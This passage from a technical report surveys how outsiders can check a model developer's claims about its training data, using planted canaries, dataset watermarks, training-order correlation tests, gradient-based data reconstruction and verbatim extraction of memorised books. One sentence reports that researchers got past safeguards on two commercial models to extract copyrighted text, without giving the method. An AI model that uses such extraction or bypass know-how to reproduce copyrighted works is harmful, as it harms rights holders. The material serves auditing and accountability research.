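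Those p-values come from a t-test, though, and the lemma doesn't fully cover them. Rastogi and colleagues chose one version of each exam at random. If there were ten versions, that choice alone could guarantee a p-value no lower than 0.1. Any smaller p-value assumes that the model has no general preference for one key's wording. They found no false positives at the 5% level in their checks, but a separate draw for each question would remove the need for this assumption.

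The usual formula for a watermark's p-value assumes that the observations are independent. Early experiments for *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the model, the texts and the key can interact in ways that break this assumption. The paper replaces the formula with a ranking test like that of Zhang and colleagues. The owner scores the real key and many random ones on the suspect model, and the p-value is the real key's rank divided by the number of keys.

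They tested this by fine-tuning a model with 1.7 billion weights on documents about fictional events. Detection was perfect when the model saw enough marked text, but close to guessing when marked text made up about 0.05% of the training tokens. The newspaper's 10,000 articles would be only about 0.0025% of Fernhill's corpus. Tests based on loss were nearly perfect at all but the lowest exposures, though they used comparison texts or reference models that an outsider would rarely have. The watermark's advantage is therefore its known false positive rate, and it may well be less sensitive than loss-based tests.

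A mark that isn't random loses that advantage. *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the least predictable words in a text with even less predictable synonyms. It needed only about six marked records for a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. But it chooses the synonyms by a rule and tests for them with ordinary membership inference, so the original objection still applies.

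#### Tests that need only text output

Customers who can't see token probabilities need a mark that changes what the model writes. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, add questions to a multiple-choice exam that contain a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition", and give the same answer to every question with that phrase. They pick the answer for each phrase at random. With ten options, a model that never trained on the exam has a 10% chance of favouring the chosen answer for any one phrase. If it does so for at least seven of eight phrases, the p-value is

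$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 \approx 0.0000007$$

All five models fine-tuned on the exam reached seven or eight, while the versions without this fine-tuning never got more than one. These models had 7 to 8 billion weights, like Fernhill's, but the exam was their entire fine-tuning data. The same questions would probably leave a much weaker trace if a model saw them once among 400 million other documents.

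In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits to text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then look for those pairs in the model's output. They got p-values below 0.01 even when marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. One newspaper's share of a large corpus would be far smaller.

#### Noise added during training

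An attested run allows a mark that doesn't change the text at all. Models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Bordt and Pawelczyk had their training code add random noise $w$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the embeddings of some documents. They then tested the model with

$$z = \frac{g \cdot w}{\sigma \lVert g \rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the original embeddings would raise the loss fastest. If the noise had no influence on the model, $z$ follows a standard normal distribution whatever the model is like, for much the same reason that the lemma works. For documents that appeared only once, this test did better than a single rare token, while plain loss on unmarked documents gave no signal.

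Fernhill's code could add such noise using a seed from the regulator. A filter for odd text would find nothing, and the test needs only the final weights, the documents and the noise. Fernhill could still write deceptive code that applies the noise to the marked documents and skips others, so the regulator would have to read the code.

### What a miss can mean

Suppose only 26 of the regulator's 50 canaries pass. Fernhill may have left the documents out, but there are several innocent explanations.

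A cleaning program may have removed the strings as gibberish or discarded the documents containing them as duplicates. If it ran before Fernhill hashed the final corpus, the changed or missing documents should be visible in the record. If it ran later, the regulator would have to find the program in the attested code.

The model may also have learned the strings and then forgotten them. Wei and colleagues trained six more Hubble models, with 1 billion weights each, and inserted the extra texts during only part of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, earlier checkpoints showed memorization of them but the final model did not. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left a larger trace than texts spread over the whole run. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* that further training after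 the run can also erase a mark. They plant facts about invented people or things, which blend into ordinary text, and report that these survive later fine-tuning.

Fernhill shuffles its corpus, so the copies should be spread across the run, and the regulator can confirm this from the recorded seed.

Some training methods deliberately limit memorization. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion weights trained with "Goldfish loss", which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn whole passages. Neither model could reproduce inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights trained in the usual way reproduced most such passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures. A ranking test might still detect planted strings in a model trained with Goldfish loss, because a string can have an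 unusually low loss even if the model can't reproduce it. The regulator could at least check the attested code to see which loss Fernhill used.

The test itself can be flawed. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that both the text around a canary and the number of copies can greatly affect the result. The regulator should therefore measure the loss on each canary and its alternatives after the same text that preceded the canary in training.

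How much a miss should count depends on the chance of a hit if Fernhill was honest. If the figures for book passages apply to Fernhill's canaries, a miss with 16 copies of each canary should lower the regulator's belief that Fernhill used the documents from 50% to about 2%. With a single copy of each, a miss should lower it only to about 49%.

### Why canaries say nothing about undeclared data

Like any test of inclusion, the regulator's canaries can't show that the declared data is complete. All 50 could pass even if Fernhill had also trained on the newspaper's archive in secret.

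The newspaper could plant its own canaries in future articles. If a future Fernhill model ranked those canaries near the top while the record listed none of the articles, the newspaper would have evidence against the exclusion claim with a known false positive rate. Websites that republish articles might copy the canaries too, so a hit would show only that Fernhill had trained on the articles or on copies of them.

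It is too late to plant random strings in articles already in Fernhill's training data. The newspaper could still test those articles if they happened to contain random strings, as the posts in BLOOM's training data did, but it would have to show that the strings were random and count how many copies had spread across the web.

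## Matching weights to a recorded training order

Canaries work because someone drew them at random before training. Most training runs already contain another random draw, the order of the documents. According to its record, Fernhill shuffled 400 million documents with a stated seed. If the released weights contain traces of that order, they almost certainly came from a run that used it, which supports the origin claim. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues devised a test for such traces in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). They designed it to let developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs, but it can also link Fernhill's own weights to its record.

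### Why later texts leave a stronger trace

The test relies on models memorizing recent training texts slightly better than older ones. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) tracks the loss on one text inserted into the training of an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. The loss fell from 2.74 to about 2.48 within 25 steps, then drifted back up to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The paper compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which old writing shows faintly beneath the new.

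Part of the explanation is the update rule that most developers use, AdamW, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step before adding the latest nudge. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, treat the final weights as a weighted average of the (rescaled) nudges from all $T$ steps, in which step $i$ counts for

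$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights shrink. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 50,000, a nudge keeps about 14% of its size after 100,000 more steps. Later training also moves the model, so the old nudge may no longer help with the text that produced it.

A finished model doesn't always have its lowest loss on the last texts it was trained on. Bergsma and colleagues measured the loss of finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights on each batch from training. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the loss was lowest on batches from shortly before the end, because the final steps hardly changed the weights. When the learning rate dropped sharply 70% of the way through, the loss was lowest on batches from before the drop.

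Researchers initially missed the effect of training order. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, found memorized passages spread about evenly through the training run. Potts says it probably missed the effect because it counted only passages that a model could reproduce word for word, which hides small differences in loss.

### The test

The null hypothesis is that the released weights are independent of the recorded order, so a different shuffle would have made no difference to them. Suppose a record lists five texts, and the model has these losses on them:

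| Position in the training order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Rank, from highest loss to lowest | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts and $d_i$ is the difference between the position and the rank of text $i$. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. Five texts can come in 120 different orders, and eight of those would give a correlation of 0.8 or more. If the model is independent of the order, all 120 were equally likely, so the p-value is 8/120, or 0.067.

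Nobody can list every order of a million texts, but a checker can shuffle the recorded positions $m$ times and recompute the correlation each time. If $k$ of the shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{m+1}$$

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that this p-value is exact. Under the null hypothesis, the real order and the $m$ shuffled ones are all random orders with no connection to the model. When the checker ranks all $m+1$ by their correlation, breaking ties at random, the real order is therefore equally likely to take any rank, so it comes first with probability $1/(m+1)$.

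This proof assumes nothing about the texts, because the shuffle was as likely to put an easy text early as late. Duplicates, near-copies and pages that other websites quote can't produce false positives more often than the p-value allows. The checker also doesn't need a held-out set, because documents from early in the run serve as the comparison for later ones.

The proof works only if Fernhill shuffled its corpus. If Fernhill had sorted the corpus by date or saved the cleanest pages for the end, an unrelated model might also predict the later pages better or worse than the earlier ones. Many developers do save better text for a final stage of training. In such cases, Kuditipudi and colleagues recommend using only the order within a stage, as long as the developer shuffled that stage's data.

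For large samples there is a shortcut, since the correlation can be converted into a t-statistic:

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.01 over one million texts gives a $t$ of about 10 and a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. A text's position would explain only 0.01% of the variation in the ranks, but a million texts are enough to show that the correlation isn't due to chance.

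Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. The formula gives the number of texts at which a typical result would reach a p-value of $10^{-8}$. The times are based on their figure of 75 minutes for a million 64-token texts, with a model about Fernhill's size on one A100 graphics processor.

| Correlation | Texts needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3,150 | 14 seconds |
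| 0.01 | about 315,000 | 24 minutes |
| 0.001 | about 31.5 million | 39 hours |

#### Subtracting a reference model

Kuditipudi and colleagues correct for how predictable each text is by subtracting a reference model's loss on the text from the tested model's loss. The reference model must be independent of the recorded order. They then correlate the differences with that order. The correction typically cut the number of texts needed by a factor of ten.

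The choice of reference model matters a great deal. These are the results for pythia-6.9b-deduped, a model with 6.9 billion weights, using 20 million tokens:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights, different data | 0.008 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.001 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | $8 \times 10^{-20}$ |

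The best reference is a model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. Nobody has trained one for Fernhill, so an outsider would have to use something more like the Llama model. Getting from 0.008 to $10^{-8}$ would then take about five times as many texts, which is still only a couple of hours of computing.

### Results on Pythia and OLMo

The Pythia models come in two versions, one trained on the standard Pile and the other on the Pile without duplicates ("deduped"). Each version has its own random order. On texts from the deduplicated Pile, the loss of pythia-6.9b-deduped fell visibly as the texts got later in its training order. The loss of pythia-6.9b on the same texts was almost unrelated to that order. With 100,000 texts, the p-value for the deduped model was about $10^{-134}$, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. (The comparison of reference models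 evidently used a harder sample of texts, since it gave weaker results for the same pair of models.)

Other Pythia models show the same contrast:

| Model | p-value, order of the standard Pile | p-value, order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | $10^{-184}$ | 0.95 |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | $10^{-157}$ |
| A 6.9b deduped model trained with another seed | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | $10^{-60}$ | 0.91 |

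The third model had trained on the deduplicated Pile, but in a different order from the one tested, and the test found no match. The test differs from dataset inference mainly in that it detects the order of training, so a model trained on exactly the same documents in a different order won't match.

The false positive rate also looks right in practice. The paper reports 40 comparisons, each between a Pythia model (or a fine-tuned version of one) and the full training order of the Pile version it had not trained on. The smallest p-value was 0.014, about what would be expected by chance in 40 comparisons.

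#### A model with the wrong label

The last row of the table is a real case of final weights contradicting a developer's account of training. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated Pile. The test found no trace of the training order for that dataset and a very strong trace of the order for the standard Pile.

A large p-value alone would mean little, but an earlier deduped model of the same size, from a separate run, had a p-value of about $10^{-78}$ for the deduplicated order. A correctly labelled model should have had a very small p-value too.

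*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* repeated the same model's first training steps on both versions of the Pile. The runs on the standard Pile consistently ended closer to the published weights, although none reproduced them exactly. Its author calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" that the label was wrong. Some files published as the standard 2.8b model also turned out to be copies or near-copies of the "deduped" one, and a hash wouldn't have exposed either problem.

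Fernhill's model would be a good candidate for the test because it is close to pythia-6.9b in size and amount of training data. If a million of its documents showed no correlation with the recorded order, even with a suitable reference model, that would be strong evidence against the origin claim. The outsider would first have to check that Fernhill's training settings hadn't weakened or shifted the effect.

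Bergsma and colleagues can predict how well a model will remember each part of its training run from the learning rate, the weight decay and the amount of training data per weight, all of which should be in the attested record. Their predicted curves had correlations of about 0.98 with the measured ones. A checker could correlate the losses with the predicted curve instead of with each text's position in the training order, which should help if the best-remembered texts came well before the end. The proof allows any measure of agreement that the checker chooses before seeing the results.

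#### After further training

Unlike a hash, the trace of the training order can survive a lot of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived, by the original developers or by others, from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Some had been trained to follow instructions or give answers people prefer, and others were averages of several fine-tuned models. The abstract reports p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases, although the detailed results show seven exceptions.

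Four of the seven exceptions came from Pythia models, all with 1.4 billion weights. Three of those four had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models. Someone could hide a model's origin this way, but only by damaging the model. The other three exceptions came from OLMo models and still had p-values below $10^{-4}$.

The training order also remained detectable after the model continued training on more text. The order of the first 70,000 steps of pythia-6.9b-deduped was still detectable after another 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$ from 40,000 texts. One OLMo model trained on a further 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data. Detecting the order of that first pass took 256 million tokens of test text and gave a p-value just under $10^{-4}$.

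The trace gets weaker as the amount of data per weight grows. Bergsma and colleagues found this in models trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight, and the OLMo results fit the pattern. Testing an OLMo 2 model with about 7 billion weights, trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, gave a p-value of about $10^{-14}$ from a million texts. This implies a correlation of about 0.008, a tenth of the figure for pythia-6.9b-deduped. Testing models trained on much more data than Fernhill's may therefore require millions of texts.

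Training order may be detectable from a model's internal activity as well as from its loss. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion weights on six sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell facts in the first set from facts in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, it was still right about 63% of the time. Anyone with Fernhill's weights could try this on documents from its corpus, fitting the classifier on half of them and testing it on the rest. It is unknown whether this would work after ordinary pre-training.

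#### When the checker sees only text

The order test could also help a customer who has no weights file to hash, because it needs only the model's predictions on training texts. If the service doesn't report token probabilities, the customer can give the model the start of a training text and see whether it produces the next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this for 3 million texts with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model. One try per text gave a p-value of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$, and four tries gave $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$.

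They also developed two tests, both harder to use, for people who can't query the model and have only text that it may have written.

A test can count how many short runs of words a text shares with each batch of training data, then check whether it shares more with later batches. For text from a checkpoint of pythia-6.9b-deduped, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. The test might help estimate how much of a large website came from a given model, but a few social media posts would be far too little text.

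The other test repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. It needs much less text. With 640 tokens from an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, though it varied widely because there were only two retrained models. These p-values are approximate, and in small-scale experiments the test stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as many documents as the original training used. The test also requires a checkpoint from near the end of training, which Fernhill has kept private.

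### From a correlation to the origin claim

Suppose an outsider downloads a million pages from Fernhill's corpus, confirms each one by its hash, and uses the recorded seed to work out when the model saw it. Missing pages shouldn't bias the result, because whether a page survives on the web doesn't depend on where the shuffle put it. Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise point out that a developer who wants to keep most of its data private could disclose the order of only one part, such as its Wikipedia articles.

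If the correlation is again 0.01, the outsider can be confident that the recorded order influenced the weights, provided the order really was random. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could take a finished model, measure its loss on every document, and write a record that lists the documents with the lowest loss last. This would produce a very large correlation even if the model was not trained in that order.

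A short seed makes this kind of forgery much harder. Fernhill could still search for the seed that best fits a finished model, but a 64-bit seed has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values. If the shuffling program works properly, there is about a 1 in 7,000 chance that any of them would produce a correlation of 0.01 over those million texts by luck. The outsider should read the shuffling code to check that it has no hidden way of arranging the documents. Drawing the seed in a public lottery before training would rule out a search.

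A trick that takes less compute would be to take a finished model from elsewhere and train it briefly on the last part of the recorded corpus. This would lower the loss on those documents and produce a correlation across the whole run. To catch this, the outsider could test each tenth of the run separately, since the order within each tenth is also random. If the model was trained in the recorded order, the last few tenths should each show a correlation, though the earliest may not, because of the forgetting that Wei and colleagues observed.

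The same approach gives some support to the inclusion claim. If Fernhill skipped all its declared medical pages, the losses on those pages should not correlate with the pages' recorded positions, even if losses on the rest of the corpus do. Skipping a random fifth of the pages would again shrink the effect by only about a fifth.

#### Compared with a signed hash

A hash and an order test answer different questions about the released weights:

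| | Signed hash of the weights | Order test |
|---|---|---|
| Is this exactly the file in the record? | Yes or no, with near certainty | Cannot tell |
| Did the recorded run help to produce these weights? | Only if the hardware and the code are trustworthy | Yes, with a known false positive rate, if the order was random |
| Does the check still work after fine-tuning? | No | Usually |
| Does it work without the weights file? | No | Often, with enough queries |

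The order test and the signed hash work well together. If someone steals Fernhill's signing key and attaches its record to an unrelated model, they can make the hash and signature match, but the order test should fail. If Fernhill fine-tunes its model on the newspaper's archive after the recorded run, the order test will probably still pass, but the hash won't match.

A positive result also links the weights only to a training order, which more than one run can share. All the Pythia models of one version saw the same data in the same order, so each correlates with that order. Fernhill could carry out its declared run to create the record, then repeat it with the same seeds and the newspaper's archive mixed in. If it released the second model, that model would still pass the order test. Only the hash prevents this, and it depends on the hardware and code being trustworthy.

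#### Extra training that the test would miss

The order test can't show that the declared data is complete. Fernhill could have trained on the archive before, during or after the recorded run without removing the correlation. Before the run, it could have secretly trained a model and used it as the starting point. During the run, it could have inserted undeclared batches between the declared ones, which would leave the relative order of the declared documents unchanged. After the run, it could have trained the model much further, since the trace in pythia-6.9b-deduped remained after its training was doubled.

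A related test might catch some cases where the model was trained before the run. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that a model's random starting weights give it arbitrary preferences that remain faintly visible after training. Their method, SeedPrint, feeds random inputs to two models and finds the parts of the output that both favour most strongly. It then checks whether those parts rise and fall together across inputs.

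Li and colleagues trained four small models from different starting weights. Comparing each model with its own starting weights gave p-values from $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to 0.0006. Comparing models with each other's starting weights gave p-values from 0.035 to 0.43, even though all four had trained on the same data in the same order. These p-values are less reliable than those of the order test, because Li and colleagues use random numbers in place of unrelated models. Their experiments with 7-billion-weight models covered only fine-tuning, so the method may not work over a full training run of Fernhill's size.

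An outsider could regenerate Fernhill's starting weights from the recorded seed and compare them with the released model. If the training code had replaced the starting weights with a model that Fernhill trained in secret, the faint match should be missing. Fernhill would still pass both tests if it started the secret training from the recorded starting weights.

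## Finding data nobody declared: reconstruction and verbatim extraction

The newspaper knows which articles it is worried about, but someone who doubts Fernhill's completeness claim, that it trained on nothing outside the declared corpus, may not know what the extra data would be. The tests so far all start from known text. Membership inference and dataset inference need a suspect article or archive, canary tests need planted strings, and the order test uses only the documents Fernhill declared.

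Testing every other page on the web wouldn't help much. Suppose Fernhill secretly trained on a million of a billion undeclared pages. Suppose also that the checker's test catches 5.7% of the pages used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about what LiRA achieves at its best after one pass. The test would correctly flag about 57,000 pages and wrongly flag about 10 million. Searching the web would also miss anything that never appeared publicly there, such as private emails.

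Researchers have tried to find undeclared training data by working backwards from a change in the weights to texts that could have caused it, and by getting models to write out text they were trained on.

### Working backwards from the weights

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for clues to the data in the change that fine-tuning made to a model. Their method, SELECT, needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning and a large pool of public text. For each text $x$ in the pool, the checker computes the nudge $u(x)$ that training on it would give the starting weights, and then the score

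$$u(x)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting weights and $\theta_f$ for the final ones. The score is high if the nudge is large and points in the direction that the weights actually moved.

The texts with the highest scores tend to be near-repeats of each other. SELECT therefore adds texts one at a time, looking for a set whose combined nudge points in the same direction as the change from fine-tuning. Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning raised both by the same amount. Text A would nudge them by 1.0 and 0.6, text B by 0.9 and 0.5, and text C by 0.3 and 0.8. A and B have the highest scores, but together they nudge the first weight much more than the second (1.9 against 1.1). A and C are the better pair because they nudge the two weights almost equally (1.3 and 1.4).

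The nudge from a text also changes during training. The checker has no checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning, so SELECT substitutes points on a straight line between the starting and final weights and averages the nudge over them.

Morris and colleagues judged the selected texts by training the starting model on them and measuring how well it did the original task. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights on AG News, a set of news items in four categories. SELECT then chose 1,000 texts from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and the fine-tuned model assigned each one a category.

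| Task | Random texts | Texts chosen by SELECT | Original fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia article), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO (web documents), perplexity | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. The last row is for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights. The paper's abstract describes MSMARCO as the fine-tuning data for this experiment, but its results section describes it as the pool. On a smaller Llama model, SELECT reached 2.61, and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63.

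These texts are useful substitutes for the fine-tuning data, but they aren't the data itself. The Wikipedia pool contained no AG News items, yet a model trained on the selected passages could sort news fairly well. In the Llama experiment, Morris and colleagues also measured how far the selected texts were in meaning from the true ones. The distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random texts, so by this measure the selected texts were essentially no closer to the true ones than random texts were. The distance fell to 0.685 in a separate check that replaced all the selected texts with true ones.

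SELECT may do better if the pool contains the true data. As Morris and colleagues increased the true data's share of the pool, accuracy rose and the distance fell. They conclude that a checker might be able to "locate" leaked data this way, though they don't report how many of the selected texts came from the true data. A bad pool can greatly reduce accuracy, which was only 36.3% on AG News when the pool was film reviews.

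An outsider can regenerate Fernhill's starting weights from the recorded seed, but they are random numbers, and 300 billion tokens of training separate them from the final weights. Morris and colleagues tested only three passes over 10,000 short texts. SELECT would be better suited to a chatbot that Fernhill made by fine-tuning its released model. If Fernhill said it had used cooking recipes and SELECT picked mostly exam questions, the checker would have good reason to test whether the chatbot had been trained on known exams. The selection alone wouldn't contradict Fernhill, because one kind of text can stand in for another, as encyclopedia passages can for news.

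### Getting a model to recite its training data

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to write out a passage from its training data word for word. In the usual test, the checker gives the model 50 tokens of a text and sees whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for treating a match as evidence of memorization.

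Length matters because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With the probabilities in the earlier example, the ten-token sentence about the Lindmoor clock has a probability of about 1 in 200 billion. A 50-token passage with equally predictable tokens would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-57}$. For a model to have even a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a given 50-token passage, it must give the tokens an average probability of about 87%. Ordinary prose is far less predictable than that to a model that hasn't memorized it.

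Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) use that 1 in 1,000 chance as their cut-off in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested this cut-off on books published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 models ended. Of the roughly 62,000 overlapping passages from one novel, none had a probability as high as 1 in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

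Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 written after its training data ended. It continued 7.54% of the older passages correctly for ten tokens, but they estimate that it would do the same for 1.84% of passages it had never seen. So about a quarter of the apparent extraction could be text the model would have predicted without training on it. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match with text that turned out to be in the training data. As in WikiMIA, the two groups differ in date, so the newer passages may have been slightly harder to predict regardless of memorization. This could account for some of the gap at ten tokens,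 but probably very little at 50.

A checker can also compute a p-value for a single passage by using comparison passages in place of shuffled orders in the order test's formula. This relies on a stronger assumption, that the comparison passages match the suspect one in everything except membership in the training data. Fernhill's shuffle made every order equally likely, whereas a checker can only try to find passages that match. With 5,000 comparison passages, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. A newspaper that tested 10,000 articles that were not used in training at that level should still expect about two false alarms.

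#### A disputed measurement

The prompt can also reveal what the passage says. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper about extracting books from fine-tuned commercial models, reports that these models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that this figure isn't valid evidence of memorization. The paper counts runs of as few as five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. If a summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a night walk down to a marsh, a capable model could write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having been trained on the book.

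For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, a model fine-tuned only on synthetic stories scored 19.4%, which the paper describes as close to zero extraction. Cooper points out that the paper can't treat this score as almost nothing in a control experiment and then count the same score as a fifth of a book in the main one. Cooper doesn't dispute the longest extracted passages, which run to hundreds of words, because no summary could explain them.

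### Books in open and commercial models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues covered 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. These are the results for two of the books, with three models that had trained on both:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
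| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.40% | 0.34% |

The figures measure how much of each book lies in 50-token passages that the model has at least a 1% chance of producing when given the preceding 50 tokens. The largest Llama model wrote out almost all of *Harry Potter* when given the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". Its output had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, but the researchers had to supply the next chapter heading at the ends of chapters.

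Cooper and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose developers had not said whether they used Books3. All three models could recite distinctive passages from some of the books, so the researchers concluded that the developers had trained them on at least parts of those books. The researchers could not tell whether the text came from Books3 or another source.

Exact matching misses passages that a model reproduces with small errors. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, but at least a 36% chance of producing it or one of two close variants. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) search for the most likely continuations and add up the probabilities of those close to the original. This takes about as much computation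 as generating 20 samples, while a reliable estimate from random samples can require 100,000. For the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, allowing small changes raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Extraction can work even if the checker sees only the model's text output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Counting only long stretches of nearly exact text, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards to extract the text from Claude and GPT-4.1. Across eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

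A German court has treated recited text as evidence of memorization. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed a claim about altered lyrics and their false attribution, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT generates text probabilistically and does not store particular works. The court answered that reproducing such long and complex lyrics could not be a coincidence, according to RTTNews' *German court rules against OpenAI for using song lyrics without license*. The decision covers only nine lyrics, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the appeal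 was still pending at the end of July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the same court had also ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Because lyrics appear on many websites, ChatGPT's output alone wouldn't show which copies OpenAI had used.

### Training a model to reconstruct a text

A model may have memorized something about a text without being able to recite it. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, try to bring this out by training a copy of the model further. For each candidate text, they:

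1. Give the model the beginning of the text and sample several continuations.
2. Compare each continuation with the real one and with "distractors", the endings of other candidate texts, and reward the model according to the closest match.
3. Adjust the weights to make highly rewarded continuations more likely, and repeat.
4. Sample again after training and measure how closely the new continuations match the real one.

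They expect members to become easier to reconstruct than non-members, because this kind of training mostly strengthens what a model has already learned. The distractors keep the reward from simply teaching the model the right answer. A variant of the method uses an ordinary loss-based score to decide how much weight the real ending should get in the reward. These are the AUCs for the variant, compared with the best test that left the weights alone:

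| Members and non-members | With further training | Best without it |
|---|---|---|
| Older books and books from after 2023 | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| Wikipedia articles in versions from different dates | 0.606 | 0.543 |
| Research papers from OLMo 3's training data and later papers | 0.924 | 0.815 |

All three comparisons, like WikiMIA, involve a difference in date. This difference is small in the Wikipedia set, which has by far the lowest score. The improvement over other tests may be real, but a checker shouldn't expect an AUC of 0.92 on closely matched texts.

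The newspaper could run this test because Fernhill has published its weights. The test wouldn't help someone who has no candidate text, since calculating the reward requires knowing how the text actually continues.

### From a recited passage to a false record

Extraction can begin without a candidate. A checker can give Fernhill's model a few ordinary words, let it write millions of passages, and search the web for long matches. Suppose one of them contains 120 consecutive words from a 2019 article in the newspaper, which Fernhill says it never used. To turn this into evidence against the record, the checker should:

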